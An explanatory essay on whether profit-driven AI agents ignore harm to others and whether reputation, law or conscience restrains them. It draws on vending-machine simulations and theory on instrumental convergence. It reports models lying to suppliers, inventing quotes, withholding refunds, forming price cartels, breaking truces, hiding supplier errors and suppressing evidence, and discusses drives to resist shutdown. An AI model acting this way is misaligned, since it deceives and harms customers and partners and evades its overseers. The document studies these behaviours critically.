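# Would AI systems that pursue profit disregard harm to others, and can reputation restrain them?

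## What is a profit-motivated AI, and what counts as disregarding harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as ordering stock, setting prices or sending email, with little human direction. Suppose an agent runs a small shop and has promised a customer a $3.50 refund for a faulty drink. Nobody will force the agent to pay, and any money it doesn't send stays in the shop's account.

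A profit-motivated AI chooses its actions by how much money or other resources they bring. Such an agent counts the $3.50 refund as a cost but not the customer's disappointment. The same reasoning would lead it to keep quiet about a product that injures someone. The usual reply is that a shopkeeper who cheats gets a bad reputation and loses business, so even an agent that cares about nobody may find it more profitable to behave well. People have made both arguments before about firms and states.

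Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run businesses, put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending machine, where it promised a customer a $3.50 refund. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes its reasoning about whether to pay. The model noted that it had said it would pay, but also that every dollar counts. It considered telling the customer that the money was on its way, then dropped the idea because that would be dishonest and because she would keep emailing. It decided to pay, since answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50. (Each action used up a good deal of simulated time.) Then it reversed its decision, weighed the risk of bad reviews against the time a refund takes, and moved on to the next day's delivery. The reasoning mentions honesty, reputation and lost time, and it is hard to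 tell which of them, if any, decided the outcome.

AI agents now also run physical shops. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that agents hire staff and manage supplies in real businesses with no human making the decisions, though this is the company's account of its own work.

### Where the profit motive comes from

In the simplest case, an AI is profit-motivated because its operator (the person or company deploying it) tells it to make money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with written instructions to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs uses blunter instructions in its simulation, telling the model to do what it takes to maximise profits and that only the bank balance after one year counts. Anthropic was unsure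 how much this wording contributed to the conduct of Opus 4.6, but it warned developers to be careful about instructing the model to pursue one narrow measure of success.

An instruction to maximise profit is added to whatever the model learned about honesty in training, and it usually doesn't say whether the model may cut corners. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 models run the simulated business and, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. Some operators may like leaving this unsaid. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), reports on 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the work, participants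 were significantly more likely to cheat when an AI could do it for them, especially if they only had to set a high-level goal. "Maximise profit" is such a goal, so an operator who would never type "keep the customer's money" can type that instead and be content with the result. Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

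Training can produce the motive without any such instruction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised large language models, the text-generating systems inside most current agents, for competitive success in simulated settings. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% boost in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Such a model needn't have any notion of money, because training strengthened whatever sold, including some false claims.

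The AI might instead want money for something else. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means to the final one. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* compares money in a business to petrol in a car: the driver has to watch the gauge, but buying petrol is not the purpose of the trip. An AI's further goal could be nearly anything that takes resources. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, mentions an agent that values its firm's business because the revenue pays for its compute, the processing capacity it runs on. In his model, the agent divides that capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. Caring about profit is not always the dangerous part, since in this model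 it keeps the agent doing the useful work.

What could restrain a profit motive depends on where it came from. If it came from an operator's instruction, the operator can quickly rewrite that instruction, for example to require refunds. The same instruction may have little effect on a model whose training rewarded sales, as El and Zou's results with truthfulness instructions suggest. Whether such a model protects its reputation probably depends on what exactly the training rewarded. If it rewarded single sales and not repeat business, it did not favour keeping customers happy. An AI that wants resources for a further goal has the most reason to protect its reputation, since it may need other people's money for a long time, but it would stop doing so once it could get the resources another way.

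### Disregard, malice and trade-off

"The AI doesn't care about people" can mean several things, and a small formula keeps them apart. Suppose that an agent gives each option a score:

score = profit − w × harm

Here harm is the loss to other people in dollars, a crude but adequate measure, and w is the weight the agent puts on it. Disregard means w = 0, so harm has no influence on the choice. Malice means w is negative, so harm raises the score and the agent would give up money to cause it. In a trade-off, w is positive, but the profit from the harmful option is greater than the harm multiplied by w.

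An agent with w = 0.5 counts the customer's $3.50 loss as $1.75, which is less than the $3.50 the shop saves, so it keeps the money, as an agent with w = 0 would. The two agents act differently when harm is cheap to prevent. If a $1 warning label would prevent $10 of harm, the agent with w = 0.5 buys the label because it values the harm at $5. The disregarding agent (w = 0) doesn't, unless injured customers would cost it sales. A malicious agent would pay to remove an existing label.

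Most of the concern about profit-motivated AI is about disregard. It requires no hostility, only a goal that leaves people out. Pinter's model has this structure. In slightly simplified notation, his agent maximises

J = m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where A is the agent's total capacity, b is the part it diverts to the unauthorised task, Π is the firm's profit from the remaining capacity, and f(b) is the score the agent gets from the diversion. The more capacity all agents together divert, the likelier a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and m is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep once that risk is taken into account. Workers lose income in the same event. Their loss appears nowhere in J. Harm reaches the agent's decision only by way of the firm's profits, and if something insulated those profits, it would not reach the decision at all.

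*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which an agent whose main goal is the company's profitability finds messages from a whistleblowing employee whom the chief executive has silenced. The scenario pits profit against human safety and the law. The paper reports that models clearly acknowledged the ethical dilemma in most of the cases where they explicitly reasoned about fraud and murder before suppressing the evidence. One natural reading is that the models gave the harm some weight but gave profit more. But a language model can also write out a dilemma because people write about such situations that way, with no effect on what it does next. In that case, w, the weight on harm, was zero.

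An agent can also go from weighing harm to not considering it at all. Soltes and Jung's agents paid a fee for every token, the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, so thinking cost money. Harvard Gazette reports that the agents at first weighed refunds carefully but later dismissed most requests outright, often without review. A customer waiting for her money would not have noticed when the agents stopped considering the harm to her.

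This is why conduct alone may not settle the question. An unpaid refund fits all three descriptions. A paid refund is ambiguous too, since an agent with w = 0 will pay if it expects a costly review. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and proposed fixing prices, but would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to induce it. The model may have a conscience with odd boundaries. Andon Labs speculates instead that the boundaries depend on how easy the conduct is to detect, and little on how much damage it does.

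Fable 5 remarked that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If the model took the harm to be zero, every value of w gives the same choice, so the test can't be used to infer w. The remark could equally have been an excuse. In a better test, treating people well would reduce profit only slightly, misconduct would be very unlikely to be exposed, and the agent would believe that the people are real, though that belief is hard to arrange.

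### The vocabulary of reputation

Some terms from economics come up constantly in arguments about whether a bad name can restrain an agent.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty | Someone who deals with the agent directly: a customer, supplier, lender or partner | The customer waiting for her $3.50 |
| Third party | Someone whom the agent's actions affect but who has no dealings with it | A neighbour who hears the drinks cooler all night |
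| Externality | A cost that an action puts on a third party and that the actor does not pay | The neighbour's lost sleep |
| Reputation | What others expect of an agent because of what they know of its past conduct | Regulars expect the shop to refund faulty drinks |
| Reputational loss | The future income an agent loses because others learn of its misconduct, apart from fines and damages | The sales that disappear after a bad review |
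| Discount factor | A number between 0 and 1 that says how much an agent values the next period's income against this period's; near 1 means patient | At 0.9, $10 of next month's income is worth $9 now |

The most important distinction is between harm to counterparties and harm to third parties. A customer cheated by a shop can stop buying there, but a neighbour disturbed by its noise has no business to withdraw. The shop's reputation protects him only if its customers hear about the noise and mind enough to go elsewhere. Pinter gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of an externality from AI agents. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

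Reputational loss excludes fines and damages. If a regulator fines the shop $500 and customers then spend $2,000 less there, the reputational loss is $2,000. Because this loss lies in the future, the discount factor applies to it. Andon Labs in effect sets that factor to zero at the end of the simulated year, since later income doesn't count toward the result. A review that would drive away all the shop's customers the month after therefore costs the agent nothing. The deterrence condition is an inequality that holds when the expected reputational loss outweighs the one-off gain from misconduct.

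### Law and conscience

Law and conscience also restrain people and firms, and their effects are easily mistaken for those of reputation. Courts and regulators can make a shop pay even if none of its customers ever hears of the case. Conscience here means only that w is above zero, so that harm counts even when nobody will find out. This definition implies nothing about whether an AI has feelings. The law has almost no effect on a $3.50 refund, because hardly anyone sues over that amount. An agent with a conscience still has a reason to pay, because it said it would and the customer is out of pocket. If it cared only about its reputation, it would have a reason to pay only when refusing would cost it more than the refund in lost business.

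An agent can respond to both law and reputation without caring about anyone. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses a thought experiment in which an AI has all the world's financial information and all its laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". The expected result is a stream of loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. The paper argues that sanctions would surely fail in that case, because people can't punish conduct they don't notice. Bad reviews would fail for the same reason. The alternative is an agent that regards itself as bound by the law, but whether researchers can build one is an open question. It is also unclear whether they could recognise one, given how often AI agents find shortcuts through the measurements meant to assess them.

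Soltes told Harvard Gazette that the agents' reasoning can sometimes resemble mens rea, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind, but that it is unclear whether the deploying company, the model's developer or the manager who chose to use the agent should be held legally responsible. He suggests that the manager might be the most straightforward choice, but notes that a manager who has to check every decision loses much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

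It is already hard in practice to tell whether an AI is acting from conscience or from fear of exposure. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models and that the testers found none of the earlier deception. A short post, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), calls the model more aligned, meaning closer to what its developers intend, but also "scared of getting caught". Either trait would lead to the same behaviour while someone is watching. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model's successor, Claude Opus 5, reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. On that reasoning, neither law nor reputation gave the model a reason to answer the emails, and nor did conscience.

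The remaining questions are whether the profit motive leads AI agents to harm people when harm is profitable, and when a bad reputation costs enough to prevent that harm.

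## Why would an agent that pursues gain disregard people its goal leaves out?

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a conference talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

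In this argument, the robot's only goal is to win at chess. It wins no games while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. It wins more games if it thinks better, so it has a reason to improve its software and get more computing power, which takes hardware, energy and space. Most of these resources already belong to somebody. But nothing in the robot's goal makes ownership matter, so if taking them works better than buying them or doing without, the robot takes them. A profit-motivated AI reaches this point sooner, because acquiring resources is its goal from the start.

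Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He doubts that barriers would be enough, since a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. He proposes building in human values along with the intelligence.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent AI could want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, better technology, and resources.

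Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps going as long as it has no better use for the resources and checking has no relevant downside.

An agent whose goal leaves people out would still treat them as owners of resources, as possible threats and, Bostrom adds in a footnote, as physical resources themselves. He accepts that someone might arrange things so that promoting human welfare is the best way for the agent to achieve its goal. The agent would then cooperate, but only until it expected to do better by not cooperating. Likewise, an agent that is honest only for the sake of its reputation would stop being honest once it expected to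 gain more from dishonesty.

Bostrom also describes a reason for a selfish agent to stop being entirely selfish, though he doesn't present it as a solution. The agent may lose good deals because partners can't trust it to keep its side. It could then have an instrumental reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and to let others verify the change, although verification is the hard part.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

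Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. The AI's objective rewards only J of them (J < L). A constraint that rises with every attribute limits which combinations are possible, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

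If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase an attribute the objective rewards. That would raise the objective, so the original state couldn't have been the best one available.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. A balanced system can give each attribute 5, for a total value of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system sets diversity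 and well-being to zero and raises the other two to about 7.07 each. Both rewarded attributes rise by 41%, but the total value falls to about 14.1. The system does this without any hostility to the community, because cutting diversity and well-being frees attention and screen space for the attributes it is rewarded for.

A further theorem shows that if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level. The theorem also requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one natural way to meet this condition. For example, some extra revenue may be worth a slightly duller feed, but at some point more revenue is no longer worth a still duller one.

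All of this assumes that nobody changes the objective and that the AI optimises it to the end. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones, which is easier to dispute, because many things people care about help a business make money. A factory owner who cares only about output still needs workers who are well enough to come in, and a shopkeeper who cares only about sales needs customers who will come back. A good optimiser protects an omitted good that contributes to the rewarded one. Reputation is a connection of this kind, which the model leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that an omitted attribute may reach its minimum without the result being bad, and an enforced law could set a tolerable minimum.

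They also give two remedies. The first is for the AI to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, but that is hard to arrange because the problem arose from nobody being able to list them all. The second is for people to keep revising the objective as they see what the AI does. In the model, this reliably improves outcomes if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one.

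Revising the objective works only if the AI lets people do it, and Bostrom argues that it has a reason to refuse, because an agent whose goals have changed will do less for the goals it has now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues instead that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### A factory upstream

Suppose an AI agent runs a factory and chooses how many units, q, to make. Its profit is

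profit = 10q − q²/2

and each unit does 6 of harm to people downstream, who buy nothing from the factory. This harm is an externality.

One more unit adds about 10 − q to profit. An agent that cares only about profit keeps producing until this reaches zero, at q = 10. An agent that counts the harm in full stops at q = 4, where the extra profit has fallen to 6, the harm from one more unit. An agent that gives harm a weight w between 0 and 1, as in the formula for disregard, malice and trade-off, chooses q = 10 − 6w.

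| Weight on harm (w) | Output (q) | Profit | Harm | Profit minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 49.82 | 56.4 | −6.58 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 45.5 | 42 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The profit-maximising factory does more harm than it earns, so everyone taken together would be better off if it closed. Most of the damage comes from output that adds little profit. Raising output from 4 units to 10 earns the factory another 18 and costs the people downstream another 36.

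Suppose the agent can also buy a filter that costs 1 and prevents 20 of harm. An agent with w = 0 won't buy it, because its profit would fall from 50 to 49, just as it wouldn't buy the shop's warning label. This illustrates disregard better than the choice of output does, because cutting output to 4 would have cost the agent a good deal of profit. With the filter, the agent lets 20 of harm happen to save 1, and it would do the same if the filter prevented 2,000.

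But it isn't hostile either. If the people downstream offered it 2 to install the filter, it would accept, and if the filter happened to save 2 in cleaning costs, it would have bought it already. (It might also notice that people who will pay to prevent harm are worth threatening.)

An agent needs only a little concern for others to buy the filter. Any w above 0.05 is enough, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. The agent with w = 0.1 buys it but still makes 9.4 units, so its choice of output spares hardly anyone. Slight concern therefore prevents the harms that cost little to prevent but leaves most of the others in place.

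### How much follows from instrumental reasoning alone

An indifferent agent harms people only when doing so serves its goal better than the alternatives. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He argued that the AI's choice depends mostly on how much it expects to get from cooperating compared with fighting. An AI that might win but can't be confident of it therefore has less reason to try. For example, if cooperation is worth 60 to it, a successful attack 100 and a failed attack nothing, it has reason to attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. Whether a superintelligence would gain more by taking than by trading is disputed, but an AI that runs a shop has nowhere near the chance of success that would make an attack worthwhile. Bostrom himself allows that seizing resources may not benefit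 an agent whose rivals are about as powerful as it is.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow raises a more basic objection, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to accumulate resources, since that would delay the milk.

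Gallow then asks what can be predicted about a superintelligent agent if its desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that it leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general lean towards acquiring resources, survival or self-improvement. One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the downsides hardly count. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. His answer seems right about downsides such as lost time, which may matter enormously to one agent and not at all to another. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, because greater ability lowers that risk for almost any goal.

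Tarsney (2025) wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly in reply to Gallow, and is more sympathetic to Bostrom's view. An earlier formal treatment, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and gives money as an example. Tarsney makes a similar idea precise with fewer assumptions about what the agent wants. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He also draws the agent's goals at random. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose it. If an option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Money might do this, since it raises the chance of success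 at nearly anything, though Tarsney warns that the claim is heavily idealised.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what such an agent will choose. An agent that is happy with almost anything wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few excellent outcomes, so they may choose differently between the same two options. The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when the agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, since that serves almost any goal. It may be of little use in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky.

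Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's result about money holds when the agent gives up little or nothing to get it, and Gallow's doubts are about what the agent gives up.

Neither shows that an agent seeking power must take it from other people. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. He thinks power probably does become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the proof to others.

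Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a profit-motivated AI. Gallow and Tarsney ask whether an agent with unknown goals would want resources, but an AI told to make money already wants them. Gallow's point about costs still applies. Wanting money doesn't make every way of getting it worthwhile, so even an agent with w = 0 will leave people alone when harming them would cost more than it brings in.

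### Is a language model this kind of agent?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Unlike Gallow's reluctant billionaire, who holds back because pursuing the money would take too much sacrifice, Thorstad would hold back even if it took none. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs agents that care so little about people that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment in order to gain power, and he thinks nobody has shown that we will build such agents.

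Language models might well be more like Thorstad than like the chess robot. Their developers train them to be honest and helpful, and they learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain why one shouldn't rob banks. Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

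He contrasts this with the standard examples of AI systems that ended up pursuing the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Thorstad replies that a far more capable system, which understands morality and human instructions well, needn't be given its goals so crudely. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that many examples of goals that carry over badly from training to new situations involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to what the catastrophic argument needs.

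The GPT-4o test, however, is weak evidence about conduct. It shows only that the model gives the right answer when the question nearly states it. Bostrom's claim was that an intelligent AI could understand morality without being motivated by it. A model that declines in conversation to give everyone tumours can still withhold a customer's refund when it is running a shop.

A more serious worry is that further training could weaken good dispositions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and the training process makes the ones that score well more likely. If the score is profit, training favours whatever earns more, which may include caring less about others. In the factory example, profit is 50 − 18w², so the agent earns 32 when w = 1, 45.5 when w = 0.5 and 50 when w = 0. A process that keeps the best earners will push w down even if nobody intends it to. This is consistent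 with El and Zou's finding that their models became more deceptive as training made them better at selling.

The same formula gives some reason to think that training might not push w all the way to 0. The pressure weakens as w falls: going from 1 to 0.5 adds 13.5 to profit, but going from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.18, which noisy training could easily miss. However, buying the filter would cost an agent with w = 0.1 another 1, so the pressure against even slight concern for others grows with the number of filters on offer. And a disposition to honesty may not behave like a weight. A model that won't lie gives up the whole profit from every profitable lie, so training on profit would push strongly against its honesty.

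Developers can also reward honesty during the same training and penalise deception, though this presumably works best on the deception that is easiest to notice. A model that learned honesty in conversation and profit-seeking in simulated markets could act on either when the two conflict, and only experiments can show which.

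## What do AI agents do today when told to make money?

Much of the evidence comes from one simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, restocks the machine from a storeroom, sets prices and answers customers. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

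Under its instructions, the agent's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of ...". The fictional company that owns the machine offers no help. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal halfway, even honest ones charge what they can get, and unhappy customers may demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales. The list doesn't include how the agent treated earlier customers, so an agent that ignores a complaint may lose nothing.

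Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can trade with each other and email each other or management, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. TechRepublic reports that in the July 2026 games, every email to management got the automatic reply "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon," and nobody ever intervened.

### Refunds, invented quotes and a cartel

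Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Inc., Andon Labs found it "highly motivated to win" and more inclined than earlier models to take concerning actions. The $3.50 refund was part of a pattern. Claude World reports that, in a review of its year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

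Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It got a 40% price cut from one by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had actually bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. It also claimed that competitors had offered it chips at $0.50 to $0.80 a unit, but no such quotes existed in the simulation.

In the Arena it talked all three of its competitors into a cartel, an agreement among sellers not to undercut each other. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers on purpose and denied this some simulated months later. When competitors were desperate for stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable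 markup. (Plenty of human wholesalers would do the same, though Andon Labs counts it as misconduct.)

The instructions may have encouraged Opus 4.6's conduct, since an agent told that only its bank balance counts might conclude that its employer wants it to be ruthless. But they didn't force that conduct, because other models got the same instructions and behaved differently. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds as Opus 4.6 had, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who isn't neutral, but Andon Labs' own later findings support him. The prices that GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real, and it never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

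### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May 2026, seemed to behave better than earlier models, with some price-fixing as the only remaining misconduct. In one game, the agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might use it. It found no rule against coordinating prices, accepted a deal to do so and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that left the agreed price, pointing out that it and its partner had larger reserves.

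On another occasion the model declined to collude, writing that it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had declined with the explanation that ethics and integrity mattered more than the short-term gain. Andon Labs interprets this as a change of motive, from ethics to fear of consequences. That is plausible, but a few lines of written reasoning are weak evidence of a model's motives.

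The improvement didn't last. In June, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices, though Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability".

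Andon Labs also ran the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

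Claude Opus 5 went further in July, when it played six Arena games against models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, or about $1.42 per simulated year, less than half the refund Opus 4.6 had once promised a single customer. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 made up competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed that its rivals join it in dividing up the products or setting minimum prices. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

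### Why agents fix prices and then cheat each other

Suppose two agents run vending machines side by side, and each pays $1 for a bottle of water. Every week 100 customers buy a bottle from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If competition pushes both prices to $1.50, each agent earns 50 × $0.50 = $25 a week. If they agree on $3, each earns 50 × $2 = $100. But if one agent quietly drops its price to $2.90, it gets all 100 customers and earns 100 × $1.90 = $190, while the other earns nothing.

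So the agreement is profitable, and breaking it is even more profitable until the partner notices. The Arena is similar because its customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Soltes and Jung watched three of their agents form a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member found that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war", according to the Harvard Gazette.

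In the example, the cartel costs customers $150 a week, which is exactly what the two agents gain together. Customers can't punish the cartel, because they see a bottle of water for $3 at both machines and don't know about the emails.

This makes Opus 5's broken price agreements harder to judge than its unpaid refunds. An agent that breaks a price agreement deceives its partner, but its customers get cheaper water. If agents reliably kept these agreements, their customers would pay more, so an agent's good reputation among its rivals can harm its customers.

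### The models of September 2026

In September, Andon Labs tested three more models, each in six solo runs and four Arena games (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). None of them colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

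Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 clearly met this standard. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It claimed, for example, to have paid $0.95 for a can of Coke that had cost about $1.20. It also said it had been with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. In another run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35. It had asked its current supplier for the $1.00 price but had not received it. The new supplier matched the false price.

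xAI's Grok 4.7 did something similar. It asked a wholesaler to match $2.45 on a drink that cost $2.55, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. Grok also refused most refunds and lied to its rivals. When suppliers mistakenly sent the same shipment twice, it hid this from them and wrote the practice into its notes as a policy, which meant it didn't have to consider the supplier's loss again.

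GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The larger GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month, never lied.

Opus 5.5 behaves more like an agent that has learned a rule against cartels, but none against withholding refunds, than like one that gives all harm to others the same weight. An agent that cared a little about other people's losses would presumably give up the practices that hurt people most for each dollar earned, and keep the rest. By that measure, withholding a refund is as harmful as running a cartel, at least the one in the water example, because each takes from customers exactly what the seller gains. Such an agent would therefore treat the two alike, but Opus 5.5 withholds refunds and refuses to join cartels. If it is following a learned rule, its record on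 cartels is a poor guide to what it will do in a situation that no rule covers.

### Does misconduct pay in the simulation?

In Andon Labs' solo runs, models that lie to suppliers do not tend to finish with higher average balances than models that don't. This suggests that lying does not make a large difference to profit.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
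| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The three honest models in this comparison average about $10,900 and the six others about $10,700. The comparison leaves out Opus 4.8, which was also honest but did much worse than Opus 4.7. Including it would lower the honest models' average.

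Andon Labs found many causes of Opus 4.8's poor result that had nothing to do with honesty. The model sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it charged far more for a Coke than its competitors did, and when sales stopped it refused to cut the price and wrote about "premium positioning". It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, and it did much better when the testers let it reason less.

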